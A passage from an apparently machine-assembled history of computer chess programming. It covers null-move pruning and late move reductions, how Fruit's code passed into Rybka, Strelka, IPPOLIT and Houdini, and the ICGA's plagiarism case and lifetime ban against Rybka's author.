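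The formula shows why. Two plies into a six-ply search, four plies remain. With *R* = 2 the test is 4 − 2 − 1 = 1 ply deep, so the opponent gets a single move to show a threat. Two plies into a twelve-ply search, ten plies remain and the test is seven plies deep. A programmer who tried Donninger's method on a slow machine and rejected it may have been right about his own program, but he might have reached the opposite result a few years later with the same code on a faster machine.

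### Late move reductions spread as code

Late move reductions save work on moves that probably won't be good enough, while null-move pruning cuts off positions that are already too good. Romstad (2005), in *About history pruning*, explained the method to a programmer who had looked for articles on it and found none. In a well-ordered list, a move that reaches beta is usually among the first few. So the engine does the following:

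1. It searches the first few moves, typically three or four, to the full depth.
2. If none of them reaches beta, it searches the remaining moves to a smaller depth, by one ply in the classic version.
3. If one of those moves does reach beta, the engine searches it again to the full depth.

Suppose a position has 30 moves, the engine searches four of them to full depth, and each extra ply multiplies the work by six. If searching one move to full depth takes one unit of work, searching all 30 takes 30 units. Searching the 26 late moves one ply less deeply takes a sixth of a unit each, which brings the total to about 8.3 units, plus one for every move the engine has to search again. The engine saves work in the same way at every deeper level.

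Romstad warned that the simple version is far too risky. Most authors never reduced captures, promotions, checks, or moves that the engine was already going to search more deeply. Many also kept statistics on how often each move had worked elsewhere in the search, and did not reduce moves with a good record. Those statistics gave the method its common name at the time, history pruning. Romstad disliked the name because the method reduces moves rather than pruning them. He preferred "late move reductions" but thought he was "quite alone" in this.

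He added a refinement that used null moves. If the engine has just reduced a move, and the null-move test right after it finds a threat by the same piece, the move was probably dangerous, so the engine cancels the reduction and searches the move to full depth.

None of this was wholly new. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Late Move Reductions* lists a 1989 article on the subject by David Levy, David Broughton and Mark Taylor, and notes that programmers had used various forms of the method for years. In 1998 Théron described a related technique by the German researcher Rainer Feldmann, which reduces the search depth when the score is above beta and the opponent has no threat.

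According to the wiki, the method became very popular in 2005, after two open source engines, Fabien Letouzey's Fruit and Romstad's Glaurung, used it. The forum threads it lists show how quickly the method spread. In July 2005 someone asked what history pruning was, and others asked in August, October and November. On 1 March 2006, Hyatt started a thread titled "late move reductions", a name that Romstad had thought only he used four months earlier. By April 2007 Muller was discussing the method's use in his miniature engine micro-Max, and in July Schröder started a thread on Fruit's reductions.

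Programmers could now read in the source which moves Fruit and Glaurung exempted and how much they reduced the others, so they could start with a set of exceptions that worked. Romstad suspected that the versions of 2005 were "very far from optimal", and later engines support this. In the wiki's list, the engine Ethereal reduces quiet moves by 0.7844 + ln(depth) × ln(moves played) / 2.4696 plies. For the twentieth move at depth 12, that is about 3.8 plies, compared with one in the classic version.

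### What the two techniques were worth

CRoberson started his thread in 2008 because Hyatt had told him at a tournament that faster hardware accounted for most of the improvement in engines. CRoberson answered that better pruning had cut the average number of moves searched per position from four to two since the early 1990s. Over 20 plies, that reduces the search by a factor of 4²⁰/2²⁰, or about a million.

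Hyatt tested the claim by removing the techniques from Crafty. He played two runs of about 31,000 very fast games with each version against other engines. In 2010 he repeated the experiment on a newer Crafty, with two runs of 30,000 games per version, and published the results in *value of LMR and null-move*. The figures are averages of the two runs, and only the differences within a column mean anything:

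| Version of Crafty | 2008 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 2637 | 2704 |
| Without null-move pruning | 2595 | 2642 |
| Without late move reductions | 2594 | 2587 |
| Without either | 2516 | 2457 |

In 2008, removing either technique lowered playing strength by about 40 points, and removing both lowered it by about 120, though Hyatt later remembered the second figure as about 100. A theoretical million-fold saving therefore added only about 120 points in play. Hyatt's explanation was that plies are no longer comparable, because a modern engine makes many more errors in each one.

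Null-move pruning and late move reductions partly replace each other, since both reduce the effort spent on unpromising lines. In 2008, null-move pruning added 42 points with late move reductions in place and 78 without them. By 2010 Hyatt had made Crafty's reductions much more aggressive, and removing both techniques weakened the program by 247 points.

Another member of the 2009 thread, michiguel, doubted that Hyatt's figures applied to simpler engines. He had removed null-move pruning from Fruit 1.0, an early version, and it seemed to lose about 240 points. He admitted that the test was not thorough and used few games, so his number is much less reliable than Hyatt's. But a larger loss in simpler engines is plausible, because they have fewer other shortcuts to make up for the missing one. Crafty also lost more from the removal when it had fewer other shortcuts.

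Results for other engines vary as well. In Hyatt's tests from the same discussion, Stockfish 1.8 lost only about 60 points without late move reductions, and nearly the same in much slower games. Schröder played 100 games between the two versions, and the complete version won 37 and lost 7, a gap of roughly 108 points, though the margin of error is wide with so few games.

Marco Costalba, one of Stockfish's founders, objected to this approach in *Hard pruning history*, where he argued that nobody can value such a feature alone because the author would have to readjust the other settings after removing it. If he is right, removal tests tend to overstate what a technique is worth, since they compare a tuned engine with one that hasn't been retuned.

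Even by the low estimate, an author who used neither null-move pruning nor a substitute of the kind Théron described gave up 40 points, which is more than half the 68-point spread among the top six engines on equal hardware in 2001.

### A paper, a title and a program

A programmer in 1993 could not easily measure how much null-move pruning strengthened his program. If about a fifth of the games were draws, he needed around 250 games to be reasonably sure of a 40-point rating gain. At an hour a game, that took ten days of continuous play on one computer, and testing each change to the depth reduction *R* or to the rule on repeated passes took another ten days. In 2008 Hyatt expected a university cluster to finish eight runs of 32,000 games in about eight hours.

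Engine authors therefore relied on other people's evidence, and found results from games the most persuasive. Kaissa's developers had mentioned the null move as one heuristic among several, but Moreland, who wrote a strong engine, said in 2000 that if it was in Kaissa, it was not in any literature he had seen. Donninger's article reached the amateurs, and it fully described the recursive method and gave results from real tournaments. Fritz's tournament win then persuaded many of them to use the larger reduction, though a few rounds were weak evidence and opening preparation also helped Fritz in the deciding game.

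Engine authors had reason to be wary of published results. David-Tabibi and Netanyahu's own improvement, verified null-move pruning, confirms a successful null-move test by continuing with a slightly shallower search. Their engine scored 68.5 out of 100 against its older version, a gain of about 135 Elo points. But according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Null Move Pruning*, Hyatt tried many variations and found that it did not help Crafty at all.

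Working code spread late move reductions faster than Donninger's article had spread null moves. Anyone could compile Fruit, switch the reductions off, and measure the difference. But by 2005 engines also searched deeper, so a reduced search still found most threats, and programmers had learned from ten years of using null moves that careful skipping could work. Shallow searches were partly why Hyatt and Moreland had shelved their similar shortcut in 1996. If someone had published Fruit's code that year, readers might well have decided that the reductions were too dangerous.

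## How did code and ideas pass between open and closed engines after 2005?

Fabien Letouzey's engine Fruit helped to spread late move reductions, and he published the source code of every version until the summer of 2005. Vasik Rajlich studied that code while writing Rybka, a closed engine. Anonymous programmers then reverse-engineered Rybka and published the results, which Robert Houdart drew on for another closed engine, Houdini. At each step, programmers argued about whether ideas, rewritten algorithms or actual code had passed from one engine to the next.

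### Fruit 2.1

Letouzey released the first version of Fruit in March 2004. The last open version, Fruit 2.1, came out under the GPL in 2005, but accounts differ on the month. *Plagiarism in Game Programming Competitions*, an article by Van den Herik, Plaat and colleagues, including ICGA officers, says that Letouzey decided to publish some time after the 2005 world championship, held in Reykjavik in August. It also quotes the ICGA's investigators, who dated the release to about six months before the first Rybka beta of 5 December 2005, or around June.

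The investigators were right about when Fruit's code became public. A note from Debian (2005) records that a volunteer, Oliver Korff, packaged Fruit 2.1 for the operating system on 30 June 2005, so the code was public about six weeks before the championship and more than five months before Rybka's release.

In Reykjavik, Letouzey entered a newer version of Fruit and scored 8½ points out of 11, two points behind Anthony Cozzie's closed engine Zappa. He kept that version's source private. According to Chess Express' blog post *free fruit* (2007), he worried that other programmers would enter Fruit in competitions as their own work. For a time, he sold the later versions on his website.

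Something close to what he feared happened at the next championship, in Turin in 2006. After four rounds the organisers excluded the engine LION++ 1.5 because two experts had inspected it and found no original work. Its programmers had credited Letouzey in their code comments. The rules required them to name other authors "in the application details", and they had taken "application" to mean the program instead of the entry form. The ICGA accepted this explanation and let them enter a later tournament with a different program.

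Other developers said they had built on Fruit, so there is no doubt that its code passed to their engines. Thomas Gaksch turned it into Toga II, and Ryan Benitez into Gambit Fruit. Letouzey transferred his copyright to the Free Software Foundation, which allowed the GNU Chess developers to base their version 6 on Fruit 2.1. GNU's *Background of v6* describes him as version 6's main contributor.

It is harder to tell what developers of closed engines took from open ones. Riis (2012), in *A Gross Miscarriage of Justice in Computer Chess (part two)*, argued that nearly all of them learned from Fruit, and pointed out that Hiarcs made its biggest jump in twelve years only six months after Fruit 2.1 came out. Søren Riis, a computer scientist at Queen Mary University of London, was a moderator of the Rybka forum, so he was not neutral. He thought most of Fruit's ideas were old, but that Letouzey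 had expressed them more cleanly and efficiently than anyone before him.

That timing fits his argument, but Riis also wrote that ordinary computers had become fast enough by 2004 or 2005 for programmers to test their changes properly. Better testing would have helped all of them at about the same time, even without Fruit.

### Rybka

Rajlich, an International Master (one title below grandmaster), started work on Rybka in 2003. In January 2004 it came 53rd out of 54 in an online tournament. He said in Chess Daily News' *Interview with IM Vasik Rajlich, author of Rybka chess program* that Rybka had been his full-time job since October 2005. In December 2005 he released Rybka 1.0 beta without its source code, and it won a tournament in Paderborn that month, ahead of Zappa, Shredder and Fruit.

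The ICGA's investigators later called Rybka's improvement "baffling". They estimated that its rating had risen from about 2064 to 2919 in a little over a year, whereas programs usually gain at most 50 to 100 points a year after their first year. The early figure comes from a single tournament, so the exact gain is unreliable, but it was clearly enormous.

Rajlich never hid his interest in Fruit. "I went through the Fruit 2.1 source code forwards and backwards," he said in an interview in December 2005, adding that he "took many things". He described these as specific tricks, mostly in the search, and a general philosophy of how an engine should work. Rybka's release notes also included thanks to Fruit. But he guessed that Rybka would have been only 20 points weaker without Fruit, which van den Herik and colleagues found hard to believe.

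Rajlich had also been fairly open about his own ideas. On the last day of 2005, *The man behind Rybka and his thoughts as posted here on CCC* (Byrne, 2005) collected old forum posts in which Rajlich discussed programming, as clues to how Rybka worked.

In 2011 the ICGA decided that Vasik Rajlich, who wrote Rybka, had taken far more than ideas from Fruit, including almost the whole evaluation function, and banned him for life. Programmers still dispute the verdict. In ChessBase's *A Gross Miscarriage of Justice in Computer Chess (part four)*, Rajlich says that he used many ideas from Fruit but that his source code was original.

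Whatever Vasik Rajlich took from Fruit when he wrote Rybka, he added a good deal. ChessBase's *Thoresen Chess Engines Competition* (2017) compares Rybka 2.2 with the last version of Fruit, which came out about nine months later. On one processor, Rybka was rated 2887 and Fruit 2785.

### What Rybka's display concealed

While searching, an engine normally displays its depth, the number of positions it has searched, and the line of play it expects. Rybka's figures were deliberately wrong. Rybka 1.0 beta subtracted two plies from the depth it displayed. For its position count, it counted only one kind of event in one of its five search routines, multiplied the total by eight, and then altered the last few binary digits so that users would not notice that every number was a multiple of eight. The displayed count was typically about a tenth of the true figure.

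Rajlich made Rybka look slower, and many users concluded that it was a slow engine with a lot of chess knowledge, but it searched quickly and deeply. Schröder had done the opposite with Rebel, making it look faster than it was to please a reviewer.

Christophe Théron, the author of Chess Tiger, suggested how this could benefit an engine's author in the forum thread *What Strelka tells about Rybka's nodecount and depth*. An engine's score for a line of play is its evaluation of the last position in that line. If the engine doesn't display the last few moves, a rival cannot tell which position the score belongs to, and so cannot use the scores to work out the evaluation function. A false position count makes the search harder to understand. Théron added that customers liked a "slow" engine. The altered digits might also have served as a fingerprint for recognising copies.

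Théron thought Rybka hid three plies. Another member corrected him, giving the address of the instruction that subtracts two, and suggested that his figure came from a later version. They could argue in this detail because anyone with a copy of Rybka could examine its machine code.

### How to take an engine apart

A programmer who wants to reverse-engineer an engine can proceed like this:

1. He runs the compiled file through a disassembler.
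2. He looks for a landmark. Every engine that uses the common protocol has to print words such as "depth" and "nodes", and these words remain readable in the compiled file. The instructions that refer to them belong to the routine that reports on the search.
3. He works outwards from there. The reporting routine receives its numbers from the search, and the search calls other routines to make moves and evaluate positions. He gives each routine a name when he recognises what it does.
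4. He rewrites the routines in a language such as C, by hand or with a decompiler, a program that produces a rough first version.
5. He compiles his reconstruction and has both engines analyse the same positions. If their scores differ, he has made a mistake somewhere.

The landmark in step 2 led to Rybka's false depth and speed figures. One experienced programmer found out how Rybka falsified its position count around January 2006, about a month after the release. He said nothing in public for two years because he did not want to upset Rajlich. A small patch, which its maker described in the thread *Rybka 1.0 Beta Node Count Patch*, later made the program display its real depth and speed.

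The later steps are much harder. In the thread *Vas about IPP engine*, Hyatt explained that a good compiler mixes the instructions from one line of source code with those from other lines, so that the processor doesn't have to wait for data. Many different source programs could compile to the same instructions, so nobody can recover the original source code with certainty. In another thread, *Are these persons incompetent ?*, one member called the claim to have fully understood Rybka "a lie" because he considered the task so large.

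Someone taking an engine apart can run their copy as often as they like, stop it at any instruction, and inspect its memory. The engine's author has no way to notice or prevent this, and can't take back a program once it is sold. Even if nearly all customers lack the skill or interest, one person who succeeds can publish the result for everyone.

Fruit made Rybka even easier to reverse-engineer, because someone who knew Fruit's source code could recognise familiar methods in Rybka's machine instructions.

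Riis wrote that a 1991 European directive allows reverse engineering to make programs work together, but forbids it for building a competing product. That rule is hard to enforce against people who publish under false names.

### Strelka

In May 2007 a Russian programmer using the name Yuri Osipov released a closed engine called Strelka. Users soon noticed that it gave the same analysis as Rybka 1.0 beta in many positions and had some of the same bugs. Osipov said that Strelka came from Fruit. He said it resembled Rybka because Rybka also came from Fruit, and because he had tuned his evaluation function to be as close to Rybka's as possible.

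The thread about Rybka's position counts opens with a comparison of the two engines on one test position. Both first wanted to move a knight, then switched to the same bishop sacrifice:

| When the engine switched to the sacrifice | Rybka 1.0 beta | Strelka 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Time used | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Score | +0.73 | +0.73 |
| Depth displayed | 13 | 15 |
| Positions searched, as displayed | 1.3 million | 11.7 million |

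The engines apparently did the same work, but Strelka reported more of it. On other positions, Strelka's count was eight to 25 times Rybka's.

In January 2008 Osipov published the source code of Strelka 2.0. Rajlich said the code made it obvious that Strelka was a clone of Rybka 1.0 beta, with some improvements. He claimed the source as his own and planned to release it under his name, but later decided not to.

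Letouzey described Strelka differently in an open letter of January 2011, which van den Herik and colleagues reprint. He called it "a whole re-write" of Fruit's algorithms, similar to a translation, with some new ideas added. He wrote that it was not a verbatim copy of Fruit, because someone had typed all of the code himself, and he saw no legal problem in the re-write. He also noticed that many names of constants and functions were identical to Fruit's.

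Both men may have been right about Strelka. If it reproduces Rybka and is also a rewrite of Fruit, then Rybka itself looks like a rewrite of Fruit, as Letouzey hinted in his letter. But function names do not normally survive compilation, so Osipov must have taken those in Strelka from Fruit's source. He may also have used Fruit to fill gaps in his understanding of Rybka, which would make Rybka look more like Fruit than it was. There was probably little room for this, because a programmer who compared Strelka 2.0 with Rybka's compiled file, almost line by line, found only a handful of small differences.

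Strelka therefore passed on rewritten algorithms and exact numerical values from Rybka 1.0 in readable form. Developers of other closed engines could now study Rybka's methods quickly, without a disassembler.

They still could not learn how Rajlich had arrived at the numbers. According to Riis, someone later emailed Rajlich while pretending to be Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who worked on Rybka's evaluation function, and tricked him into explaining how he tuned it. Riis offered no proof, and he was writing in Rajlich's defence.

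### IPPOLIT

On 6 May 2009 some chess programmers found a web page with the source code of a previously unknown engine called IPPOLIT. Its authors called themselves Yakov Petrovich Golyadkin, Igor Igorovich Igoronov and Roberto Pescatore. Golyadkin is the clerk in Dostoevsky's *The Double* who meets an exact copy of himself, and Roberto Pescatore is Bobby Fischer in Italian.

Hyatt tested the engine and found it "Very strong. Very buggy." Even though he counted each crash as a loss, it did better than any other engine with published source he had tried. His first impression was that somebody had decompiled an engine and edited the code until it was just about readable. Gian-Carlo Pascutto, who wrote the engine Sjeng, thought the code's odd appearance was what one would expect from reverse engineering.

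Rajlich wrote that IPPOLIT was "disassembled Rybka 3 with changes". He said the changes were considerable but left no doubt about its origin. Rybka 3 had gone on sale on 6 August 2008, nine months before the programmers found the page.

Osipov, who had done much the same to Rybka 1.0, compared the two engines. Both had separate basic routines for White and Black, and a similar table for the value of each combination of pieces. Both also stored an opening value and an endgame value in a single number. The most telling similarity was that both checked whether it was time to stop searching only when White made a move. Nothing in chess requires this, so two authors are unlikely to have chosen it independently.

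Osipov also found that IPPOLIT stored its search results in a way closer to Fruit's, and that it searched 85% more positions per second than Rybka 3. Another member listed further differences, including in search, evaluation, use of time and endgame knowledge, and Osipov agreed.

In the thread *And the Ippolit author is*, Joona Kiiski, one of Stockfish's founders, offered an explanation that fits both lists. He was sure Ippolit's authors had decompiled Rybka, seen how it worked, written a very similar search and evaluation, and then improved them. He thought most chess programmers, including Rajlich, did something of this kind, but that the Ippolit authors' fear of giving their names suggested they had done something illegal.

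A page on Schröder's website offered more specific evidence. IPPOLIT's source came as one long file, which is what the Hex-Rays decompiler produces. Hyatt scorned this claim in *Evidence that Ippolit was based on decompiled engine*, although in the earlier thread he had taken the code for edited decompiler output.

Others doubted that IPPOLIT was a clone. ChessBase's 2017 article reports the objection that nobody making a clone would remove useful functions, such as the ability to run on several processors. The objection is weak, because anyone reconstructing a program by hand might well leave out the most complicated parts. Rajlich could have settled the matter by publishing Rybka 3's source, but he released only small parts of it at most.

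Some forums refused to carry links to code of doubtful legality, and few people heard of IPPOLIT until October 2009. Several rating lists also boycotted it. Its authors released successors under new names, in the order Igorrit, RobboLito and IvanHoe, according to posters in the forum thread *IPPOLIT*. Other programmers built their own engines from the code, including Fire, Bouquet and Vitruvius. Anyone could now read the source of an engine rated about 3100, roughly 200 points above the first Rybka, though the ratings come from different lists.

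### Houdini

Houdart released Houdini in 2010 without its source code. He acknowledged on his website that it would not be nearly as strong without many ideas and techniques from IPPOLIT and Stockfish. According to ChessBase's article, this acknowledgement stayed on his site until version 5. The article also mentions a claim that he built his early versions directly on RobboLito's code, but the acknowledgement covers only ideas and techniques. Questions about Stockfish's code came up again with Houdini 6.

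Some evidence on Houdini's origins came from the moves it chose. Don Dailey, the author of Komodo, had written a tool that measures how often two engines choose the same move in a large set of positions. Kai Laskos, a member of the computer chess forums, used it to sort engines into families. He found that Strelka 2.0 was very close to Rybka 1.0 beta, and he grouped Loop and Onno with Toga, and Houdini with IvanHoe and the rest of the IPPOLIT family.

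These results show that the engines play alike, but not why. Riis, who published them, wrote that many authors tuned their engines to imitate a stronger one, sometimes over millions of games. An engine tuned this way could resemble the stronger one without sharing any code, and an author who copied code could make the engine play differently by changing its weights.

Early in 2011 Houdini 1.5a beat Rajlich's Rybka 4 in the final of the first TCEC season. Houdini's author openly credited an engine that most programmers believed was a reconstruction of Rybka 3.

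### How long the secrets lasted

| What Rajlich kept secret | On users' machines from | What revealed it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to play like Rybka 1.0 beta | December 2005 | Strelka, compiled, May 2007 | 17 months |
| Rybka 1.0 beta's methods, in readable form | December 2005 | Source of Strelka 2.0, January 2008 | 25 months |
| Rybka 3's methods, in readable form | August 2008 | Source of IPPOLIT, May 2009 | 9 months |

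These times are upper limits on how long the secrets lasted, because a rival who took Rybka apart for his own use had no reason to say so. The programmer who kept quiet about the position count was taking Rybka apart within weeks of the release.

Strelka did Rajlich less damage than IPPOLIT did because it revealed an old engine. By January 2008 he was selling much stronger versions, and he released Rybka 3 seven months later. IPPOLIT revealed Rybka 3 while it was still the current version, and he did not release Rybka 4 until a year later, in May 2010.

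Rajlich later offered a version called Remote Rybka, which ran on a cluster of powerful computers. Customers rented it for at least two days and used it over the internet. The program stayed on machines run by Lukas Cimiotti, a member of Rajlich's circle, so customers could see its moves and scores but had no compiled file to take apart.

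## How was the Rybka plagiarism case decided, and was the decision sound?

Rybka won the World Computer Chess Championship every year from 2007 to 2010. In June 2011 the ICGA, which runs the championship, revoked the titles and banned Rybka's programmer, Vasik Rajlich, for life. The ICGA's officers had concluded that he built Rybka on Fruit and did not declare this when he entered.

The fullest published account is the article by van den Herik and colleagues. It gives useful detail on the evidence, but two of its four authors, Jaap van den Herik and the ICGA's president, David Levy, had voted to find Rajlich guilty, so they are poorly placed to judge whether the ICGA treated him fairly.

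### Rule 2 and the earlier cases

Tournament Rule 2 began: "Each program must be the original work of the entering developers." Teams whose code was "derived from or including game-playing code written by others" had to name the other authors, or the source of the code, on their submission form. The tournament director could exclude "close derivatives of others" after taking expert advice, and could demand a listing of all the game-playing code. The rule's one example of how to recognise a close derivative was that it played nearly all the same moves as another program.

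Neither "original" nor "derived" had a definition. Every engine in the championship used alpha-beta search, which none of the entrants had invented, so an original program could clearly contain other people's ideas. "Derived" might cover only pasted code, or also a formula that a programmer had read and then written in their own code.

The ICGA had excluded three notable entrants before Rybka. At the 1989 microcomputer championship in Portorož, the organisers threw out Quickstep after four rounds because it was an unauthorised version of a commercial program, Mephisto Almeria. In Graz in 2003, the organisers banned List because its author refused to let them inspect his code. In Turin in 2006, they excluded Lion++, an engine built on Fruit, after it failed separate inspections by two researchers, Jonathan Schaeffer and Yngvi Björnsson.

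The organisers dealt with all three cases during the event, and none of the penalties went beyond it. They acted on Rybka years later, without its source code. Rule 2 already allowed the tournament director to demand the code, but the ICGA's board, which had heard rumours about Rybka, took no action because nobody had made a clear allegation.

### From rumour to complaint

In June 2010 the programmer Zach Wegner published a comparison of the evaluation functions of Rybka and Fruit, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Chris Whittington* page. Letouzey had left computer chess by then and did not know about the comparison. In his open letter of 23 January 2011, he explained that he had learned only the day before of any connection between Strelka and Rybka. He wanted to correct people who had quoted him as not caring whether Rybka came from Fruit. He had been unconcerned only about Strelka,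 which he thought was a free program.

Levy wrote to Rajlich on 2 February and got a reply two days later. Ed Schröder, the author of Rebel, reproduced the reply in the forum thread *FIDE Rules on ICGA*. "The Rybka source code is original," Rajlich wrote. He added that he had used lots of ideas from Fruit, as he had said many times, and that both engines used ideas common to all of computer chess. He called the document under discussion "horribly bogus" because the supposed Rybka code in it was "just someone's imagination".

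On 1 March, 14 chess programmers sent the ICGA a formal complaint. The signatories included Letouzey, Wegner, Meyer-Kahlen, Théron, Romstad, Dailey and Schröder. They described Rybka as an advanced derivative of Fruit, alleged that it broke the GPL, and asked the ICGA to treat its later versions as derivatives until someone proved otherwise.

Levy and the board appointed a secretariat of three to run the investigation: Hyatt, the author of Crafty; Mark Lefler, who wrote the engine Now; and Harvey Williamson, a member of the Hiarcs team. Authors of past tournament entries and other experts joined a panel and shared findings on a private wiki. Levy also invited Rajlich to join the panel, but he declined. Levy wrote to him at least five more times between March and June, sometimes attaching evidence, but by his account never received a serious defence.

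### Comparing a compiled engine with published source

The panel had Fruit's source code but only compiled versions of Rybka, so its members had to reverse-engineer Rybka, as Strelka's and IPPOLIT's programmers had done. They examined versions from before Rybka 1.0 beta up to 2.3.2a, and spent most of their effort on 1.0 beta.

Fruit's evaluation could not have appeared word for word in Rybka, because the two engines store the board differently. Fruit keeps a list of squares and records what stands on each. Rybka uses bitboards, numbers of 64 binary digits in which each digit stands for a square, so one number can show where all the white knights are. Anyone who moved an evaluation function from one system to the other would have to rewrite almost every line. In the ChessBase interview *ICGA/Rybka controversy* (2012), Levy said it was "not an issue about verbatim copying". In his view, an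 engine converted in this way was still a derivative.

Wegner therefore compared what the routines calculated:

| Part of the evaluation | Rybka compared with Fruit |
|---|---|
| Value of each square for each piece | Same formulas for pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens; very similar for kings |
| Mobility | Same simple count for knights, bishops, rooks and queens |
| Safety of the king | Same procedure |
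| Pawns | Same measures of isolated, doubled and open pawns; very similar for backward, candidate and passed pawns |
| Rooks and queens | Same treatment of the seventh rank, and for rooks also of open files and distance from the king's file |

The king safety procedure is an example of what the engines shared. The engine finds the pieces that attack squares around the enemy king, adds up their values, which depend on the type of piece, and multiplies the total by a weight that depends on the number of attackers. The result is a danger score. In an invented example, a knight counts 20, a rook 40 and a queen 80. If the knight and rook attack and the weight for two attackers is ½, the score is 60 × ½ = 30. If the queen joins them and the weight rises to ¾, the score is 140 × ¾ = 105.

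Chess players know that attackers are more dangerous together, and a programmer could score this in many ways. Rybka used the same procedure as Fruit, and nearly everything else in their evaluation functions matched too. Rajlich had publicly said that he studied Fruit's source closely, so nobody needed to prove that he knew it. The dispute was over whether such a procedure is an idea, which anyone may take, or part of another programmer's work.

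Krzysztof Siewicz, an expert on open-source licences whom van den Herik and colleagues consulted, explained that programs have several levels of abstraction and that copyright law does not make clear at which level a similarity becomes an infringement. Relying on the panel's description of how Fruit's code was used, he still thought that the use broke the GPL and most probably infringed copyright, but Rajlich disputed that description.

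The panel presented Fruit's code beside "Rybka code" that its members had reconstructed from the compiled file. According to ChessBase, Riis defended Rajlich by arguing that they had fabricated this code to look like Fruit, and he listed ten substantive differences between the two evaluation functions. Hyatt himself had said elsewhere that nobody can recover the original source with certainty, so the wording and layout of a reconstruction prove nothing. But anyone with the compiled engine can check whether a reconstructed formula gives the same numbers as the engine, and Levy said in the interview that he had seen no innocent explanation for the overlap.

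The accusers also argued that fractional numbers in Rybka's time-management code must have come from Fruit. Riis traced them to a single mistyped character that had no effect on Rybka's play. Still, a meaningless slip in the same place in two programs is a typical sign of copying, but one such slip is weak evidence for an accusation.

### Crafty's leftovers and the rating jump

The panel's best evidence of literal copying came from versions of Rybka older than 1.0 beta. It found large blocks identical to Crafty's code, including obsolete parts and tests that Hyatt had left in by accident and that no longer made sense. Two authors are very unlikely to write the same useless code independently, even if they choose the same good methods. The panel put the amount of identical code at hundreds of lines or more, across the search, move ordering and evaluation.

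This evidence is more relevant to Rajlich's habits than to the charge, because the championships in question began in 2006, after Rybka 1.0 beta, and the panel's case about those entries was mostly about Fruit. The evidence also put Hyatt in an awkward position, since he was one of the three people running the investigation and the panel was accusing Rajlich of copying Hyatt's own program.

The jump in Rybka's rating from 2064 to 2919, which the investigators called "baffling", is much weaker evidence. The lower figure came from a tournament called ChessWar 7. The higher one seems to come from a public rating list, because Levy later gave ChessBase a rating of 2885 for the 32-bit version of Rybka 1.0 and estimated that the 64-bit version gained another 34 points, which adds up to 2919. If so, the two ratings come from different pools of players, and the 855-point gap has no definite meaning.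 Even a large gain would not show how Rajlich achieved it.

Levy's figures for Rybka and Fruit are more informative because they come from one list. Fruit 2.1 was rated 2793, so the 32-bit Rybka was 92 points stronger. Toga II, whose author openly built it from Fruit, had reached 2928. Someone starting from Fruit could therefore plausibly have reached Rybka's strength within months. ChessBase's interviewer objected that nobody gains 150 points by tuning an existing engine. Levy answered that tests with Strelka showed gains from the new board representation, 64-bit code, a form of futility pruning and retuned weights, but he admitted that the panel had not closely examined what made Rybka stronger.

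### What similarity scores can show

The panel's technical summary put Rybka's evaluation "7.5 standard deviations from other programs" but nearly identical to Fruit's. A comparison of this sort works roughly as follows:

1. The examiners draw up a list of evaluation features.
2. For every pair of engines, they judge how many features the two handle in the same way.
3. They work out the average overlap between engines that nobody suspects, and how much it normally varies. The standard deviation is the usual measure of that variation.
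4. They see how far the suspect pair lies above the average.

Suppose unrelated engines share 30 features out of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 6. A pair that shares 75 is 7.5 standard deviations above the average. If the overlaps followed a bell curve, an overlap that large would happen by chance about once in 30 trillion pairs. The real odds are less certain, because the result depends on which features the examiners list, how they count near matches, and how many engines they compare.

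The overlap between Rybka and Fruit rules out independent invention, but it cannot by itself show whether Rajlich rewrote Fruit's code or wrote new code after reading it. He said he had studied Fruit and taken ideas from it, and a programmer who did that very thoroughly would also score high. Van den Herik and colleagues wrote that the ICGA took "derived" to mean direct translation or re-expression of code, so the panel needed to show that the engines shared detailed procedures as well as a list of features.

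Chris Whittington, a British programmer and publisher who wrote the commercial engine Chess System Tal, attacked the overlap method in a series of "Minority Reports" on the Rybka forum. Judging by their titles on the Chessprogramming wiki, he argued that a feature is evidence of plagiarism only if it is unique, and that some of the material was too trivial for copyright. He was right that any programmer may use a feature such as doubled pawns. But a long series of common features, each measured in the same way, is much rarer than any one of them.

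Rule 2's example, playing nearly all the same moves, needs a different kind of test, one that counts how often two engines choose the same move. Dailey's tool, which Laskos used to sort engines into families, does this. If two engines agree in half of 8,000 positions, the sampling error is only about one percentage point, so a test of that size can reliably show that one pair is more alike than another. The test has to leave out positions with only one sensible move, such as a mate in one, because every good engine will find it.

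A move test needs no source code and takes little time, but it cannot show why two engines choose the same moves. As Siewicz pointed out, two programs may behave alike because they use the same algorithm, which copyright does not protect. The panel's summary relied on evidence from the code instead.

In 2009, Paolo Ciancarini and Gian Piero Favini had proposed comparing programs' source code with the plagiarism-detection software that universities use on students' assignments. Their method separately scores the similarity of parts such as search, evaluation and input routines, and passes suspicious programs to human inspectors. It would have suited Lion++, whose code the inspectors had, but it couldn't be used on Rybka because Rajlich never gave the panel his source code.

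### Sixteen votes and a life ban

The secretariat asked 34 panel members whether they had read all the evidence and whether Rybka had violated the tournament rules, especially Rule 2. Sixteen answered yes to both questions, and the other 18 did not vote. The ICGA kept the voters' names secret, except Ken Thompson's. Levy called the vote advisory and said a result of nine to seven would have affected his colleagues' thinking.

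The ICGA's executive committee decided the case. Five of its members took part: Levy, Björnsson, Hiroyuki Iida, Rémi Coulom and van den Herik, who had been the tournament director at all the championships in question. They unanimously found Rajlich guilty. Some wanted to ban him for ten years, but a majority chose a lifetime ban. They also cancelled Rybka's shared second place in 2006 and gave its four titles to other programs.

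The evidence is stronger for some of the five championships than for others. For 2007 it is good, because Rybka 2.3.2a came out in the week of the event and Rajlich agreed that it was a fair stand-in for his entry. For 2006 the panel had a commercial version released that same month, and Mark Watkins, a mathematician on the panel, thought Rajlich had barely changed the evaluation function between December 2005 and about the end of 2006. But the ICGA had not extensively analysed the later versions, Rybka 3 and 4. Levy told ChessBase that the later titles were cancelled because those versions would never have competed if the ICGA had discovered the earlier violations in time. In a rebuttal of Riis that the ICGA (2012) published, he added that Letouzey's name belonged on the entry form for as long as Rajlich kept developing the same engine.

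That argument stretches Rule 2 a long way. If an author replaces borrowed code piece by piece, eventually no derived code is left. Rybka may not have reached that point by 2010, but the ICGA did not show that it hadn't.

### The defence and the ICGA's replies

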